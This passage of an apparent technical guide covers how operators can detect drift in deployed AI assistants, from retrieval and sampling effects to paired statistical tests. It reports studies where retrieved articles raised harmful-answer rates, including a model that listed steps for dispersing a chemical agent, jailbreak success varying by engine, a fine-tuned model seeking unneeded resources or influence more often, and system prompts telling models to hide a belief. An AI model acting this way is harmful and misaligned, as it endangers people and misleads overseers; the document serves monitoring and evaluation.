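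Adding a Wikipedia article that contains the answer can greatly increase how often a model correctly answers a harmful question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 such questions. The models received Wikipedia articles that contained the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or random articles on safe subjects. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 41.3% of the questions when an article contained the answer, 4.3% with articles only on the same topic, and 0.3% with random articles. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 82.9%, 17.3% and 2.3%.

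The results only partly support the claim that harmless documents weaken refusals. When given articles that were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models produced harmful responses about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi 4 produced them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. In one case, Qwen noted that the documents lacked the information, then listed steps for dispersing a chemical agent. The random articles led to the fewest harmful responses in all five models, which is evidence against the idea that any long context weakens a model's safeguards. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

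A model can also refuse for different reasons. Without documents, Phi 4 declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. With random articles about gardening, it declined because the articles did not mention the subject. A test that only counts refusals would not distinguish between these responses. But the second refusal might disappear if someone added a relevant document, so a high refusal rate with one corpus does not guarantee the same rate with another.

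### When outsiders change the corpus

An assistant that searches the live web uses a collection that anyone can add to. Wu and colleagues mention reports from 2024 that Google's AI summaries recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found inaccurate or satirical pages. Grok 4 picked up the name "MechaHitler" from the web in a similar way. People can also plant documents to steer an assistant's answers.

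Web search can also change an assistant's behavior. In the study of voting advice, Grok usually refused to choose a candidate without web search. The operator has no old copy of the web to compare with the new one, but it can store the passages that the search returned for each question, then compare them with later results and replay them when looking for a cause.

### Retrieval failure or answering failure?

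When an answer gets worse after an update, the search may have missed the necessary passages, or the model may have used them badly. Three measurements help to separate these causes:

- **Recall at *k*** is the share of the necessary passages that appear in the top *k*. If *N* is the set of necessary passages and *T* the set of retrieved ones, recall is |*N* ∩ *T*| / |*N*|.
- **Overlap** is the share of the old top *k* that is still in the new top *k*, or |*T*ₒₗₔ ∩ *T*ₙₑ𝓌| / *k*.
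- **Support**, also called faithfulness, is the share of statements in the answer that the retrieved passages back up. An LLM judge usually splits the answer into statements and checks each one.

In the refund example, the necessary passages are the rule and its exception. After the new page arrives, recall at 3 falls from 2/2 to 1/2 and overlap is 2/3. Support stays at 100%, because the retrieved passages do include the promise of a refund. The next table compares this case with two other ways the same answer could go wrong.

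| What happened | Recall at 3 | Support | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new page pushed out the exception | 1/2 | Full | Retrieval |
| The search found the rule and the exception, but the assistant promised payment within an hour, which no passage mentions | 2/2 | Partial | Answering |
| The search found the rule, the exception and an outdated rule, and the assistant followed the outdated one | 2/2 | Full | Both |

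In the last case, both measurements look perfect even though the answer is wrong. Only comparing the answer with the correct one, or checking for outdated passages, would reveal the error.

Overlap alone is a weak warning sign. In Ning and Li's experiment, questions whose answers flipped had slightly less overlap than the others (0.83 passages out of eight, compared with 1.23), but the relationship was too irregular to use for predicting which answers would change. Low overlap may only mean that the search found the same fact on different pages. High overlap can also be misleading, because a single changed passage can be the one that matters, as in the refund example.

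Recall requires someone to label the necessary passages for every question. Joren and colleagues avoid this by having a language model judge whether the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged correctly in 93% of 115 cases that people had labeled. If the passages are sufficient and the answer is wrong, the error probably comes from the model, not the search. But a right answer does not prove that the search worked. When the passages were insufficient, the models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, partly from knowledge gained in training and partly by guessing.

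Scores for a single release can miss errors that comparing two releases would reveal. Kim and colleagues tested four common measures, including support, on answers produced after a change to the documents or the index. The best measure detected wrong answers with an F1 score of 0.570, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. Comparing each new answer with the old one scored between 0.927 and 1.000. Much of this advantage came from the study's design, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions whose old answers were correct. The comparison would be less reliable for an operator whose old answers include mistakes, since a changed answer might be a correction.

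## How much do sampling settings and serving software matter?

Besides the system prompt and the corpus, the configuration includes the settings *t*, which control how software picks tokens, how long the model may reason and write, and how servers do the calculations. In tests of recent models, changing the temperature barely affected accuracy, but a length limit that is too low can ruin nearly every answer. Changes to serving software often alter the text of a third or more of the answers, but usually turn only a few from right to wrong.

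### Temperature, top-p and the length limit

The model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every possible next token. Software then converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) state it in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets a larger share. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0:

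| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 38% |

The formula cannot divide by zero, so at *T* = 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example with *T* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the first two tokens together reach 0.92, so the software discards the third and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.62 and 0.38. With *p* = 0.95, all three stay, so lowering *p* slightly can make a rare answer impossible.

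Operators also set a limit on the number of tokens in an answer. The limit cuts an answer off without making the model more concise. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the model Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and changed only this limit:

| Limit in tokens | Correct answers | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
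| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Raising the limit further, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven final answers and increased the average length from 290 to 293 tokens. If a score falls suddenly after a release, the share of answers that reached the limit is a quick thing to check first.

### Where temperature matters

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models at temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. *GYROval* (2026) asked eleven models about cultural values and found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the providers' recommended settings.

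The likely reason is that temperature has little effect when one token is much more likely than the rest. If there are only two candidate tokens and one has a logit 6 points higher, its probability is already 99.8% at *T* = 1, so lowering the temperature can hardly raise it. Temperature matters more when several answers are about equally likely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models chose travel destinations for two personas at three airports. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the answers became more varied in all six combinations of persona and airport, and the five most popular destinations became less consistent. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions would probably notice a change in temperature sooner than one that uses it to look up delivery times.

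Variety is useful when a system can make several attempts. If a programming tool generates ten solutions and keeps one that passes its tests, repeating the same mistake ten times doesn't improve its chances. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. Varying the temperature across attempts also helped, but it was usually only modestly better than using one well-chosen temperature.

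Reasoning models can get worse at very low temperatures because they repeat themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck in a loop in 30% of its responses to contest mathematics problems under greedy decoding. Its larger teacher model barely looped, and a higher temperature removed most of the loops. *GPTNT* (2026), a test in which pairs of agents cooperate on a bomb-disposal game, used a temperature of 0.6 because agents repeated useless thoughts and actions at 0.3 or below. Providers usually recommend between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). An operator who lowers the temperature to 0 to make answers more consistent may therefore cause a regression.

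The setting may also have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documented warning that its reasoning model accepts temperature and top-p values but ignores them. OpenRouter similarly ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Reasoning effort

Providers sometimes change the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested several effort levels with two small OpenAI models that answered survey questions in place of people. Turning reasoning on mattered more than the exact level. With gpt-5.4-nano, switching from no reasoning to low effort reduced one of the study's scores by 0.045 on one survey and 0.110 on another. Raising the effort further, to medium or high, changed that score by at most 0.031 in either model. Higher effort also made the answers less varied, whereas a higher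 temperature tends to make them more varied.

Reasoning often doesn't change a model's final choice. In *GYROval*, five models chose the same option with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of the items, and some of the remaining differences may be run-to-run variation. However, survey and value questions have no correct answer, and shorter reasoning can do more harm to a coding agent that must plan many steps.

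Reasoning tokens may count toward the length limit, so higher effort can leave too few tokens for the answer. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and kept a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 for reasoning and never reached an answer field. Accuracy was 8.4%. An operator who turns on reasoning has to raise the limit as well.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

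Engineers often set the temperature to 0 to make answers repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression suites rely on this setting, and that it does not guarantee repeatable answers. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the model's token scores can still vary slightly between identical requests.

The variation starts with rounding. Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this makes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depend on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

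The order in which numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into parts. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

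Usually the tiny differences have no effect, because the most likely token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the differences can change which one ranks first. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same question that were identical up to a certain word. For that word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model continued from different text after that.

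Horace He and colleagues measured the effect in September 2025 for *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of their post. The model was Qwen3-235B, and all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, as *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports. When the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test from 26 seconds to 42.

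Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish. Willison (2025) quotes the post's explanation that a model's calculations rarely depend on which processor finishes first, and that results vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". The fix worked, which supports this explanation. LMSYS has since built on the fix to offer repeatable answers in SGLang, a widely used serving program. An operator who rents a model cannot install such a fix and has to expect variation. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

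Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size affect accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9.15 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics contest, where each problem is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, its standard deviation was 1.04 points. The contest's small size made the instability look much larger, though individual answers were unstable on both tests. With a 32-bit format, the variation almost disappeared.

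Near-ties between the most likely next tokens make some prompts extremely sensitive to small changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensitivity to detect changes in a served model.

### Changing the number format or the serving engine

Providers can save memory and money through quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. It involves no retraining, but strictly speaking it changes *w* because it rounds every weight. Even switching between two 16-bit formats can alter many answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, which rounds more finely, on small models (up to 7 billion parameters). The answer text changed for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. They reduced the problem by recalculating the last step in 32 bits whenever the top two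 tokens had close scores. This added about 4% to the waiting time, but it stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, which busy servers easily reach.

A model's output can change without its answers getting worse. Verma compared a 16-bit version of Qwen3-14B with one quantized to 4 bits. The quantized version scored 0.7 points lower on general knowledge, 0.6 points higher on mathematics and 3.0 points lower on programming, a difference of five problems out of 164. Even if those five were the only results that changed, chance alone would produce such a one-sided outcome about 6% of the time. With a Mistral model, the quantized version scored higher on all three tests. We can't conclude from these results that quantization always harms programming, or that a good result with one quantized model applies to another.

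The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can matter more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines and a reference program on five models, with the same weights, prompts, hardware and number format. The tests used greedy decoding and processed one request at a time, so batching could not cause the differences. On grade-school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% with the reference program and 61.87% with the Ollama engine.

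That gap is the largest in the study and is not typical. With the same model and test, three of the other four engines came within a quarter of a point of the reference. For Qwen3 30B, the scores from all six engines lay within 0.09 points of each other on mathematics but differed by 5.3 points on a harder science test. Pape and colleagues trace some of the differences to some engines' default settings, which adjust token scores before a token is chosen and which an operator can correct. The rest comes from rounding differences that fast serving makes hard to avoid. The success rate of attempts to trick the DeepSeek model into harmful answers also varied by 8.9 points across engines.

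Changing one component inside an engine can change the text a model produces. Several programs can perform attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. When Verma swapped one of these programs for another, 52% to 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed. Repeated runs with the same program differed in less than 1% of cases, so the swap caused nearly all of the changes.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

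As with reworded prompts, gains and losses can cancel out in an average score. If *g* is the share of test cases that go from wrong to right and *l* the share that go from right to wrong, then

change in accuracy = *g* − *l*

share of flips = *g* + *l*

If both releases score 80%, *g* and *l* are equal, and each can be anything from 0 to 20%. Up to 40% of answers can therefore flip with no change in the score.

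Verma measured both quantities for prefix caching, a feature that stores the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them. It suits a shop's assistant well, because every request starts with the same system prompt. In one test, it made requests with a long shared beginning 5 to 8 times faster. To see what else it changed, Verma ran three models on five sets of 200 mathematics problems with the cache off and on:

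| Model | Answers with different text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

For Qwen3.5-9B, about 22 of the 1,000 problems flipped but the score did not change, so comparing averages would have missed all of these flips. Most of the new texts reached the same result in different words, so comparing texts would have raised hundreds of false alarms.

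Even when a score falls, the drop can understate how many answers changed. In the experiment by Pape and colleagues, Ollama's final answers differed from the reference on 27.4% of the mathematics problems, but accuracy fell by only 16.6 points. The other changes, on about 10.8% of the problems, were gains and losses that cancelled out or wrong answers that replaced other wrong answers.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs in 2025

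In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's report, describes each of them.

The first bug began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was sticky, so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Google's cloud platform, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were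 misrouted.

The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third involved the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chips. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the best token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it on August 26, 2025, because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding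 the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results. Ordinary rounding only affects the choice between nearly tied tokens, but this fault could discard the best token however far ahead it was. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, first described two of the bugs on September 9, five weeks after the routing error began. Several things delayed the diagnosis:

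- The company's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
- The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.
- The compiler fault came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
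- When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to traffic distribution.

The routing error was also hard to catch because it was rare. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server independently of each other, a suite of 100 requests has a 45% chance of containing no misrouted requests. Thousands of users sending many requests each will still run into the fault, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that their complaints led Anthropic to the causes.

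Some users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. It promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a test request can be misrouted like any other.

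## How can a real change be told from chance?

Before an operator can judge a difference between two releases, they need to know how much the old release's behavior varies between runs. The simplest way to find out is to run it twice on the same cases and compare the results.

### Comparing the old release with itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a null test, which compares two runs of the same setup (a model with its settings). Each of 40 setups twice answered a set of questions measuring whether a model declines resources or influence that its task does not require. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 setups, as expected from chance alone. If it had excluded zero in 15, the error calculation would have been wrong, and therefore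 unreliable for comparing different setups.

The operator should rerun the old release alongside the new one instead of relying on saved results. A comparison with last month's results mixes the effect of the edit with the effects of everything else that has changed since. In Kaplan's experiments, an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

### A paired comparison

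Suppose the online shop has 400 test cases. The old release passes 360 of them (90%) and the new one passes 348 (87%), a drop of 3 points. Sorting the cases by both results gives this table:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release passes** | 338 | 22 |
| **Old release fails** | 10 | 30 |

The 368 cases with the same result in both releases do not help to decide which release is better, which leaves the 32 flips. If the two releases are equally good, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 22 or more heads in 32 tosses is 2.5%. An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is twice that, or 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference, not the probability that the difference is due to chance.

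This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version that tests only for a decline, which would give 0.025 here. An operator has to choose between the versions before seeing the results, because choosing afterward would double the rate of false alarms.

If the operator ignored the pairing and treated the runs as two unrelated samples of 400, the *p*-value would be about 0.18, and the same data would look like weak evidence.

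Pairing helps because some cases are hard for both releases and others are easy for both. With unrelated samples, one release might have received the harder cases by bad luck, and the calculation has to allow for that. With the same cases, this uncertainty largely cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as

Var(*Ā* − *B̄*) = (Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)) / *n*

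*A* and *B* are the two releases' scores on a case, and *n* is the number of cases. The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is large when both releases tend to pass and fail the same cases. In the shop's example, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.3 points to 1.4.

McNemar's test can tell whether a release got worse, but it can miss a change in behavior. Kübler and colleagues compared quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original on about 25,000 questions. One version flipped 8.7% of the results but kept almost the same accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (one-sided *p* = 0.00002). Only the second was detectably worse, but both flipped far more results than a rerun of the original, which flipped 1.3%. The shop should also compare its 32 flips with the number between two runs of the old release. If that number is 12, the new release has probably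 changed some answers, and this would be true even if 16 flips had gone each way.

### Repeated answers are not new cases

An operator with only 40 questions might ask each one ten times and count the answers as 400 cases. Suppose two questions go from passing every time to failing every time, and nothing else changes. That produces 20 new failures and no new passes, and a test that treats the 20 failures as independent gives a *p*-value of about 0.000002. Counting each question once gives two flips in the same direction and a *p*-value of 0.5.

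Both calculations are partly right. Ten passes followed by ten failures are strong evidence that the assistant now handles those two questions differently, but very weak evidence that it has become worse on customers' questions in general, because only two of the 40 questions changed. According to Wang, someone who cares about a fixed list of questions needs to account only for run-to-run variation, but anyone who wants to generalize also has to consider which questions happened to be on the list.

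The remedy is to calculate each question's pass rate under both releases, take the difference, and base the standard error on how these differences vary between questions. Related questions also need to be grouped when estimating uncertainty. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings and calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling questions, keeping each one's paraphrases together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that treated every question as independent.

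Averaging repeated answers to each question still helps, because it reduces run-to-run variation. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would help less and less, since it cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the system under test. Lowering it can also hide drift. If the probability that the assistant answers "approved" falls from 90% to 60%, "approved" is still the most likely answer, so a test at temperature 0 would probably show no change.

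### How many cases does a small effect need?

The required number of cases depends on the size of the drop and on how many results flip. From the power analysis by Kübler and colleagues, it is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *f* / *δ*²

Here *f* is the share of cases that flip in either direction and *δ* is the true drop in the pass rate. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

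| True drop | Cases needed if 8% flip | Cases needed if 16% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 500 |
| 3 points | 700 | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 12,600 |

If 8% of cases flip, as in the shop's example, a suite of 400 cases would detect a true 3-point drop only a little more than half the time. Detecting a drop one third as large takes nine times as many cases. More flips make a drop of a given size harder to detect, because flips in both directions add noise.

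Averaging several answers to each problem can help a small test suite detect smaller differences between models. Wang considers a test of 164 programming problems on which models succeed about half the time. With independent samples, two models must differ by about 11 points to reach a *p*-value of 0.05. Pairing the models' results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

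Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing these cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that quantization caused. This is riskier for prompt edits, because a new instruction can reverse an answer that had been completely stable, whereas quantization mostly disturbs answers that were already uncertain.

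### Rare behavior

Suppose the shop runs 300 trials to see whether the assistant reveals another customer's order, and it never does. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result does not rule out a rate of about 1%. Zero events in *n* trials put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the true rate at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Three hundred answers to one question would also be weak evidence about other questions.

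Comparing releases on rare behavior is even harder. If the old release never leaks an order and the new one does so in three of the 300 cases, the exact paired test gives a *p*-value of 0.25. The *p*-value cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six flips, even if every flip is from pass to failure. But a shop should not wait for six leaks. If its rule is that leaks must never happen, one confirmed leak is enough to block a release, whether or not the old release would eventually have leaked too.

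### Comparing whole answers

A pass rate requires a rule for what counts as a pass. When nobody knows in advance what an edit might change, a permutation test can compare whole answers. *Prompt Detective*, which Levin and colleagues introduced in 2025 to check whether someone had copied a proprietary system prompt, works this way. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the procedure:

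1. Ask the model the same questions several times under each of two system prompts.
2. Use an embedding model to turn every answer into a vector.
3. Average the vectors for each prompt, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both prompts and randomly divide them into two equal groups. Average the vectors across all questions again and recalculate the similarity.
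5. Repeat the shuffling many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower.

If the prompts have the same effect, it does not matter which prompt produced which answer, so the similarity between the two original groups should be close to what shuffling typically produces. Shuffling within each question keeps the mix of topics the same in both groups. Otherwise, one group might receive more answers about abortion and the other more about taxes, and that alone would make the groups differ.

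The test needs enough answers to shuffle. With one question and three answers per prompt, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups. Swapping the groups doesn't change the similarity, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With five questions there are 20⁵ combinations, or 3.2 million, so the *p*-value can be much smaller.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for ideological edits. They had GPT-4o write five broad questions for each experiment, such as what role the government should play in addressing economic inequality. They compared neutral system prompts with versions that gave the model a religious worldview or sympathy for a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts told the model not to mention its belief openly. They also included pairs of identical prompts to measure false alarms.

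| Experiment | Model | Edits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Published Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

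The test raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts, which is consistent with the 5% level the researchers chose. It also rarely missed an edit, but most of the prompts were only a few sentences long, so the added belief made up much of the text.

The Grok test used xAI's long published prompt, which is more realistic. However, all 37 detections were of the same handwritten edit, which told Grok to favor "traditional values" and "Judeo-Christian ethics". The test detects this edit reliably, but the result doesn't show how often it would detect others. A smaller change in one line might have much less effect on the answers.

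The test also cannot distinguish an ideological edit from a harmless one. Kröger and Barkett note that in the original work, even typos in a system prompt caused detectable shifts. An alarm shows only that the answers differ, so someone still has to read them to find out how.

### What an average can miss

Averaging the vectors makes the test insensitive to rare changes. If every normal answer had the vector (1, 0) and every harmful answer had (0, 1), an edit that made 1% of the answers harmful would move the average from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01). The cosine similarity between the averages would be 0.99995, and normal variation in wording would usually hide such a small shift. If 20% of the answers became harmful, the similarity would fall to 0.97.

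Opposite changes can also cancel out, so the average may stay the same if half of the answers become harsher and the other half friendlier. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) avoids this by comparing individual answers. Its method calculates the similarity between pairs of old answers and between pairs of one old and one new answer. It then measures how much these two sets of similarities differ and uses shuffling to get a *p*-value. Answers that have moved in opposite directions are less similar to the old ones, even if their average has not changed.

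This method also depends on what the embedding model captures. An answer that promises a refund within 3 days and one that promises it within 30 days may have very similar vectors, although the difference matters to the customer. A rare change is still hard to detect because it affects only a small share of the pairs. For known dangers, a specific check on every answer is better than any measure of overall similarity.

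### Significant is not the same as material

A *p*-value mixes the size of a difference with the amount of data. With enough cases, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and with too few, a serious one does not. Rauba and colleagues therefore report the size of the shift separately from its *p*-value. For pass rates, an interval around the difference is more useful than a *p*-value because the operator can compare it with a tolerance. Here are four invented comparisons in which the operator tolerates a drop of 2 points:

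| Cases | Measured drop | 95% interval for the drop | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 to 0.8 | Real but within the tolerance |
| 2,000 | 5 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | Real and material |
| 400 | 3 points | 0.2 to 5.8 | Probably real, possibly material |
| 100 | 0 points | −5.5 to 5.5 | No sign of a drop, but a material one is possible |

The third row is the shop's example. Its interval just excludes zero, even though the exact *p*-value is 0.0501, because the interval is approximate. Running more cases would help the shop more than debating whether 0.05 counts as significant. It would be a mistake to report from the last row that the edit had no effect.

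When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. The smallest drift the tests could reliably detect depended on the behavior and the model. With 30 questions in six wordings each, it was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less consistently. With 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. On a test that small, a refusal rate that "did not change significantly" could still have fallen by 10 points.

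A finding of no change also applies only to the configuration tested. Kaplan retrained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model declined unneeded resources or influence about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 points less often. An operator who tested it with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to save money would have released an assistant that behaved very differently.

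### Many slices, many alarms

When there is no real change, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons on average. If the shop tests 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The shop's *p*-value of 0.05 would be unremarkable if it were the lowest of 20.

Combining everything into one score can instead hide a real change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven behaviors stayed the same although some of them had clearly shifted.

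Operators can keep the slices and make each test stricter. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers two standard corrections, Holm's and Benjamini and Hochberg's. Both rank the *p*-values from lowest to highest and compare each with its own limit. With five slices, the limits are:

| Slice | *p*-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
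| Delivery | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Returns | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Accounts | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Gift cards | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method stops at the first *p*-value above its limit, so it flags refunds and delivery. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method flags every slice up to the last one within its limit, which adds returns. It allows more false alarms but keeps their expected share among the flagged slices at or below 5%, at least when the slices are independent. Holm's method suits a rule that automatically blocks a release, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of slices for someone to inspect. Both corrections must include every slice the operator tested, not only the ones that looked interesting afterward.

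### Looking again every day

Repeated checks over time cause the same problem. If the shop runs an independent test at the 5% level every day and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. Checking after every new answer also increases the risk of a false alarm, even though successive tests share data. Li tested the common practice of repeating a standard test on a moving window of recent data and found that it raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

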